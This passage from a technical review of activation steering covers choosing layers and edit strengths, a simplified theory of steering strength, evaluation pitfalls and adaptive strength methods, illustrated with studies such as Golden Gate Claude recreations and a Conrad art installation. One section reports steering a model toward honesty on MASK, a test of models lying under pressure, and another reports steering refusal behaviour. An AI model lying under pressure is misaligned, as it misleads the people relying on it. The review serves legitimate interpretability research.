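For cities outside the U.S., the J-lens usually read the capital at the same layer as the country or an earlier one, at the last token. *MicroLens* suggests that the model may have memorised a shortcut from city to capital. But swapping the country changed the capital in 98% of pairs, so a pure shortcut is unlikely.

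The handoff happens at different layers for different prompts, even within one model. For simpler questions that named the country directly, it came at layer 21 or 22. A word also can't be edited until the lens can identify it, which can leave only a few layers before the handoff. In a prompt asking for the opposite of "undue", swapping "undue" for "rural" gave "urban" only at layers 18 to 20. For "comfortable", the J-lens didn't rank the word highly until layer 23, after the handoff, and the swap never worked.

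This limit applies to edits at a single token. Steering vectors are usually added at many tokens, including the ones the model is generating, so the edit doesn't have to reach those tokens through attention to an earlier one.

### Different models, different layers

A layer that works in one model does not reliably work in another. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested function vectors on 11 tasks, such as antonyms, capitals and translation, in 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

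They used the original kind of function vector, which comes from individual attention heads. They first ran the model on prompts with scrambled examples and measured how far each head's normal output restored the right answer. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the n most helpful heads:

v = Σ (average output of head j on the task), over the n chosen heads

They also tested task vectors, which replace the whole activation at one layer with the activation from a prompt containing five examples. For both methods they tried every layer and kept the best. The table shows how many of the combinations of model and task reached a given share of the accuracy that the model achieves with five examples in its prompt:

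| Share of five-example accuracy | Function vectors, default settings | Function vectors, full search | Task vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47% | 76% | 69% |
| 75% | 37% | 68% | 54% |
| 90% | 20% | 52% | 35% |
| 100% | 12% | 28% | 16% |

The full search also varied the number of heads and multiplied the vector by up to 64, but about a quarter of the combinations still failed to reach half of the five-example accuracy. The best layer varied widely between models and between tasks, and some models didn't respond at any layer. Task vectors often did well at their best layer but poorly on average across layers, so choosing the wrong layer would have made a working method look ineffective.

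Da Silva and colleagues looked for an explanation in design features such as the number of layers, number of attention heads and vocabulary size, but found no clear pattern. Training may matter more. Chat models generally responded better to function vectors than their base models did, but worse to task vectors. The models also differed in their training data and methods, so this comparison can't show which of those differences changes the best layer.

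## Why success depends on the strength of the edit

An edit at the right layer can still fail because it is too weak or too strong. The useful range is often narrow and varies with the layer, prompt and model.

### What a given strength does to an activation

Each block normalises its input, so it responds to an activation's direction and hardly at all to its length. Suppose an edit adds a vector of length 25 at a right angle to the activation. An activation of length 50 turns by arctan(25/50), or 27 degrees, while one of length 200 turns by only 7 degrees. What matters is the relative strength

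r = ‖αv‖ / ‖h‖

which, for an added vector, is the normalised edit distance. A perpendicular edit makes the activation √(1 + r²) times as long, and normalisation then shrinks everything in it by that factor:

| Relative strength | Turn | Original content after normalisation | Added vector's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 7° | 99% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 27° | 89% | 45% |
| 1 | 45° | 71% | 71% |
| 2 | 63° | 45% | 89% |
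| 10 | 84° | 10% | over 99% |

An edit at a relative strength of 2 removes nothing from the activation, but the next block receives the original content at 45% of its usual size. That content includes the question the model is answering and the sentence it is writing. Strong edits can therefore damage the generated text regardless of which concept they represent.

Activations usually get longer with depth, so the same α gives different relative strengths at different layers. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an activation's length is very roughly equal to its layer number. A vector of length 8 then has a relative strength of about 2 at layer 4, 0.5 at layer 16 and 0.3 at layer 27. Testing the same vector at each layer therefore compares strong early edits with weak late ones. A difference in means computed separately at each layer partly corrects for this, because it tends to get longer as the activations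 do.

### What the theory predicts

In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) derive how the output changes with α when the edit is a difference in means. Their model is far simpler than a transformer. It stores one vector h for each context and computes the logits as Wh, with no layers, attention or normalisation. Concepts are disjoint sets of tokens, and each context contains tokens from only one concept. A token is more likely after a context from its own concept than after a context from any other concept. They also assume that the model has learned its training data's probabilities exactly.

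Under these assumptions, the edit's effect on a token depends on one number, the token's log-odds:

M(z) = average of log p(z | context) over the positive contexts − the same average over the negative contexts

M is positive for tokens in the target concept and zero or negative for all others. Adding αv to a context's vector adds αM(z) to each token's logit, apart from a constant that the softmax cancels. The edited probabilities are therefore

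p_α(z) = p(z) · e^(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′) · e^(αM(z′))

Suppose "espresso" starts at 1% with log-odds of 3, "coffee" starts at 9% with log-odds of 2, and all other tokens share the remaining 90% with log-odds of 0:

| α | espresso | coffee | Both coffee words | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9% | 10% | 90% |
| 1 | 11% | 38% | 49% | 51% |
| 2 | 41% | 50% | 91% | 9% |
| 3 | 69% | 31% | 99% | 1% |
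| 5 | 94% | 6% | almost 100% | almost 0% |

The probability of "coffee" rises at first and then falls, even though the token belongs to the target concept. A token's probability rises only while its log-odds exceed the average over the edited probabilities, and that average increases with α. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that every token's probability rises and then falls, except that tokens with the highest log-odds always become more likely and those with the lowest always become less likely. Tokens outside the target concept peak at a lower α than tokens inside it. There can therefore be a range of α in which the model is likely to express the concept and can still use several different words for it.

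As the edit gets stronger, the total probability of the target concept rises along an S-shaped curve and never falls. In the example, it goes from 91% to almost 100% as "espresso" becomes the dominant word. A measure based only on concept words would therefore rate the strongest edit highest, even though the model is then about to repeat one word endlessly.

For small α, the model's average prediction loss (its cross-entropy) rises by

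½ α² · (the variance of M over the next token, averaged over contexts)

The increase in loss has no linear term in α, so a weak edit raises the loss very little. In a perfectly trained model, this increase is the KL divergence between the original and edited predictions, which fits the quadratic growth of the side effect that Sadeghi and Becker used to match their edits.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that, in real transformers, adding αv at every token and increasing α without bound makes the logits approach W_U · norm(v). This is the result of applying the logit lens to the steering vector itself, and the prompt no longer has any influence on it. This limit may explain why, in Bhalla and colleagues' experiments, overly strong lens edits made the model repeat the topic's own word, while a steering vector made it repeat "initially".

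### How well real models agree

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven models with up to 8 billion parameters, using twelve concepts such as joy, lying and medicine. As strength increased, the probabilities of most plotted tokens rose and then fell, and a few kept rising. But they plotted only the tokens that were most likely at a very high strength, so the plots show less about the rest of the vocabulary. The theory predicts that these tokens should be the ones with the most extreme log-odds. This held only at the last layer, where the real computation is closest to the simplified model, and generally failed in the middle layers.

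The prediction about cross-entropy held in every model. On a million tokens of web text, the loss was U-shaped around α = 0 and levelled off at high strengths, as expected once the output stops depending on the prompt.

The S-shaped curve for concept probability was less reliable, and the paper describes it as "more often true than false". Some curves dipped because the most likely token had become a hyphen or a full stop. When Gemma 3 1B was steered toward evil, success seemed to rise early because the judging model accepted words such as "cold" and "sad". A stricter judging prompt removed most of that early rise. With the usual prompt, the judging model accepted any word related to the concept, even in text that made no sense, so a clean S-curve doesn't mean the text was still usable.

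### How narrow the useful range is

The curve is different for whole answers. Bas and Novak tried strengths from 1 to 20 at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. For most of their 50 behaviours, expression peaked at a low or moderate strength and then declined, while coherence and relevance fell throughout the range, approaching zero. A few formatting styles kept improving with strength. The peaks were higher for personas such as pirates than for personality traits, which is hard to reconcile with their final comparison, where personality traits averaged 91 out of 100 and personas 67.

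Bas and Novak also checked whether the training examples could predict how well a vector would work. Across the 50 behaviours, the separation between positive and negative examples had almost no correlation with the steering score (−0.045). Braun and colleagues had found that steering works better when the two groups are further apart. The two studies may not have measured the same thing, because Bas and Novak describe their measure as a difference between activations in one place and between trait scores in another. The raw size of a gap is also hard to interpret without the spread within each group.

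For a vegan persona, adding training examples raised the best steering strength. Bas and Novak take this as a sign that better data allow stronger steering. Another possible explanation is that the gap between the groups shrank as they added examples, so the vector became shorter and needed a larger α to reach the same relative strength.

An attempt to recreate Golden Gate Claude with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and an Eiffel Tower feature shows the same problem for SAEs. At layer 15, where activations have a length of about 15, the best edit was roughly half that long. Weaker edits did little, and much stronger ones produced strings such as "E E E E". The useful range of strengths also depended on the prompt. When asked who it was, the model described itself as a large metal structure at a strength of 8 and wrote gibberish at 11. When asked for business ideas, it showed no obvious effect at 8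 and clearly mentioned the tower at 11.

The best strength was about twice the feature's highest recorded activation, whereas Anthropic had used ten times the maximum for its Golden Gate Bridge feature. Ten times the maximum here would be about 48, or three times the length of the activation vector. Strengths set as multiples of a feature's maximum evidently don't carry over between models. Even the best fixed strength scored 0.44 on an AxBench-style scale, compared with 1.67 for a prompt.

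In *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon*, Wei, Cayley and colleagues (2026) varied both the layer and the strength of steering for an art installation in which Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct endlessly continues Joseph Conrad's novella about a ship in a storm. Their steering vector is the mean activation on 74 calm passages minus the mean on 117 stormy ones. They tested it at all 28 layers, with eight relative strengths from 0.05 to 0.5, generating 4,480 continuations. A linear probe scored how stormy each continuation was, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated its coherence from 1 to 5. Conrad's own passages averaged 4.9 for coherence.

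The edits gave the most control in the middle layers at moderate to high strengths, but they also made the text less coherent there. Since every layer received the same relative strengths, differences in activation length can't explain why the middle layers responded most. It was also easier to make a calm passage stormy than to make a stormy one calm.

The probe can give broken text a very high storm score, so Wei and colleagues could not choose just the settings with the most extreme probe scores. They discarded every setting with an average coherence of 2.5 or less and kept eight of the rest, whose coherence averaged 3.5.

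### How strong edits mislead

Researchers often check fluency with perplexity, which is e raised to the average negative log probability of the tokens. Highly predictable text, such as a phrase repeated in a loop, has very low perplexity. If a model gives each repeated token a probability of 95%, the perplexity is 1/0.95, or about 1.05, which is a far better score than good prose gets.

Perplexity rises when the output collapses into unrelated fragments. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong et al., 2025) reports a perplexity of 28 for one overly strong method on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 5 for a milder edit on the same task. Low perplexity, however, can mean either fluent text or a repetitive loop, and counting repeated phrases is an easy way to tell them apart.

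Coherence ratings can miss repetition as well. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* steered Llama 3.3 70B toward honesty over five turns of conversation. A fixed-strength edit and two adaptive edits all kept coherence close to the honest model's, but the fixed edit reused more sentences and four-word sequences from earlier turns than either adaptive edit.

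A strong edit can also succeed by disrupting the model's normal processing. In *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. They found a vector that marks an object as relevant to the question. If the question asks how many shapes are green, adding this vector to the activations for a blue cross can change the answer from 1 to 2, and subtracting it from the activations for the green shape can change it from 1 to 0.

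Random vectors, if strong enough, also sometimes changed 1 to 0 and "yes" to "no", because destroying the representation of the object is enough to produce those answers. Song and colleagues therefore found the strength at which random vectors began to work and tested only weaker edits. Below that limit, their vector still changed about 60% of counts and nearly all answers on the other two tasks. Turning 1 into 2 is also a better test than turning 1 into 0, since damage alone is unlikely to add an object.

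Pooling different cases can also create a false effect. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, a probe direction steered reasoning errors no better than a random one. An early summary showed the error rate rising from 5.3% to as much as 30.3%, but it pooled cases in which the model had ignored a mistake inserted into its reasoning, corrected it or carried it through. The error rates in these three groups were about 0%, 0% and 94% at every steering strength, so an equal mix averages about 31% without any steering effect.

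Steering along eight directions at once, at the strongest setting, changed the outcome for 14 of 57 carried-through mistakes. Disruption is also most likely at that setting, so an equally large edit along eight random directions would be a valuable control.

A random direction with no effect is a more convincing control when the tested direction has one. In *CBMAS*, Ismail, Kuang and colleagues (2026) used the tested direction to steadily shift GPT-2 small's preference between a reassuring and an unsympathetic answer, while random and perpendicular vectors left it nearly unchanged. They measured only the next token, so we can't tell whether longer text would have collapsed.

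### Putting the tools on equal terms

Because each tool has its own useful range, any comparison needs a rule for choosing strengths. Bhalla and colleagues compare tools at equal edit distance. Sadeghi and Becker compare directions at an equal side effect on unrelated text, and AxBench lets each method use the strength that scores best. The choice can decide the winner. Here are invented results for three edits, with the share of good answers followed by the side effect in brackets:

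| Edit distance | Edit A | Edit B | Edit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 40% (0.04) | 20% (0.01) | 5% (0.01) |
| 0.4 | 25% (0.16) | 45% (0.04) | 30% (0.04) |
| 0.8 | 0% (0.64) | 35% (0.16) | 60% (0.16) |

At an edit distance of 0.2, A has the highest success rate. At a side effect of 0.04, B has the highest rate at 45%, compared with 40% for A and 30% for C. When each edit uses its own best strength, C has the highest rate at 60%.

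Comparing edits at equal distance favours those along directions to which the model is sensitive. It also counts the reconstruction errors of lenses and SAEs as part of their edits, and the ranking of methods can depend on which distance the researcher picks.

Comparing edits at equal side effect corrects for sensitivity, but only for the damage that the chosen text and measure can detect. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, this correction narrowed the gap between probe-like directions and the mean difference but did not reverse it.

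Testing each tool at its best strength is closest to how a user would apply it. But the best strength depends on the score used, and a method with more settings to try is more likely to score well by chance unless the final test uses new prompts.

Results from Vogels and colleagues show that testing a vector at only one strength can be very misleading. For refusal in Llama 3.2 1B, a difference-in-means vector at strength 1 corrected 73% of the unwanted answers, the best result of the four methods. At strength 1.5 it corrected 5%. For a preference about immediate rewards in Llama 3.1 8B, the stronger edit corrected 40% and the weaker one 17%.

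One compromise is to maximise the target behaviour while keeping quality above a set minimum. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* sets that minimum at 90% of the well-behaved model's coherence. Under this rule, fixed and adaptive edits restored honesty and compassion to similar levels. However, the fixed edit lowered scores on general knowledge and chat benchmarks the most, even though the edits had been matched on coherence.

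The lenses' lead at equal edit distance could partly reflect the model's sensitivity to output directions, so their better trade-off between coherence and success is stronger evidence. AxBench's main comparison leaves the lenses out, so it doesn't show how well they would perform at their own best strength under its stricter grading.

### Letting the input set the strength

If the best strength changes from one prompt to the next, a fixed α will be too weak for some inputs and too strong for others. Vogels and colleagues therefore choose a new α for each token and layer. They push as far as they can while keeping the activation within the range seen in examples of the target behaviour:

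maximise α subject to d(h + αv) ≤ ε

Here d is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation is from the examples' average in units of their spread in each direction. The limit ε is set so that 95% of the examples fall within it. Squaring the condition gives a quadratic equation in α, so the largest permitted α has an exact formula. If no α brings the activation within the limit, the method uses the α that makes d smallest.

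In one dimension, suppose the examples average 10 and the limit allows values up to 14. A token at 6 then moves by 8 to reach the limit, and a token at 13 moves by only 1.

They compared this method with two fixed strengths and with MERA, an earlier method that sets the strength according to how far a token falls short of a threshold. The scores are the net share of unwanted answers corrected, averaged over six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters:

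| Method | One-token answers | Open-ended answers | Perplexity of open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution steering | 0.38 | 0.54 | 4.7 |
| MERA | 0.32 | 0.18 | 7.7 |
| Fixed strength 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 4.6 |
| Fixed strength 1 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 4.3 |

MERA came second on one-token answers and last on open-ended ones. On open-ended answers, the stronger of the two fixed edits also lost its lead over the weaker one. The two settings used different tasks, but the results probably changed partly because damage accumulates when an edit acts on every token of a long answer. On refusal in Gemma-2-2B, MERA's average strength was more than twice that of in-distribution steering, and the text it generated collapsed.

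The advantage of in-distribution steering over fixed strengths is less certain than the averages suggest. On the open-ended refusal task, a fixed strength of 1 corrected almost the same share of answers (0.84 against 0.86) and had lower perplexity in all six models. In-distribution steering's higher average came from the other two tasks, where the fixed edits achieved little and may have been too weak. A fixed strength tuned for each task would be a stronger baseline.

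The adaptive edits in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* use a probe to decide which tokens need changing. Let ρ be the token's position along the steering direction and m the probe's boundary between good and bad behaviour. Tokens above m stay as they are. Below it, one method moves the token to a fixed target among the good examples. The other reflects it across the boundary:

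h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v̂

where v̂ is the steering direction scaled to length 1. With α = 1 and m = 2, a token at −1 moves to 5, while a token at 1.5 moves only to 2.5.

On MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure, the fixed-target method raised Llama 3.3 70B's honesty score from 53.6% to 81.2%, and reflection raised it to 75.5%. These results don't include a fixed-strength edit for comparison, so the evidence for adapting the strength is the smaller loss of capability and the reduced repetition. Reflection preserved capability best. The fixed-target method lost some capability on Llama when steering toward honesty, because it sets the strength from a reading of each token, and many tokens in ordinary questions fell on the wrong side of the boundary.

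Wei and colleagues adapt the strength by trial. For each new passage, the model generates eight candidates, one for each combination of layer and strength, and the researchers keep the one whose probe score is closest to the target storminess for that point in the story. The scores of the selected passages had a correlation of 0.96 with the target. Using only the setting that best matched the target in advance gave 0.80, and describing the desired weather in the prompt gave 0.36.

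Using the same probe to select and score the passages inflates the first figure. When the artist behind the project rated shuffled passages without seeing their targets, the correlation was 0.88 for adaptive steering and 0.29 for prompting. This supports steering's advantage over prompting, although steering had eight attempts at each passage and prompting had only one.

Adaptive steering improved control, but a language model judged 58% of the resulting passages to be degenerate, meaning that they were incoherent, drifted away from the story or began to sound like a chatbot. The rate was 65% with the single setting, 50% without steering and 44% with prompting. With a long context, rejecting suspect candidates before choosing among them cut the rate by a factor of two to three. It also reduced the correlation with the target from 0.96 to 0.79, because many passages that the probe had scored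 as calm had merely drifted away from the story.
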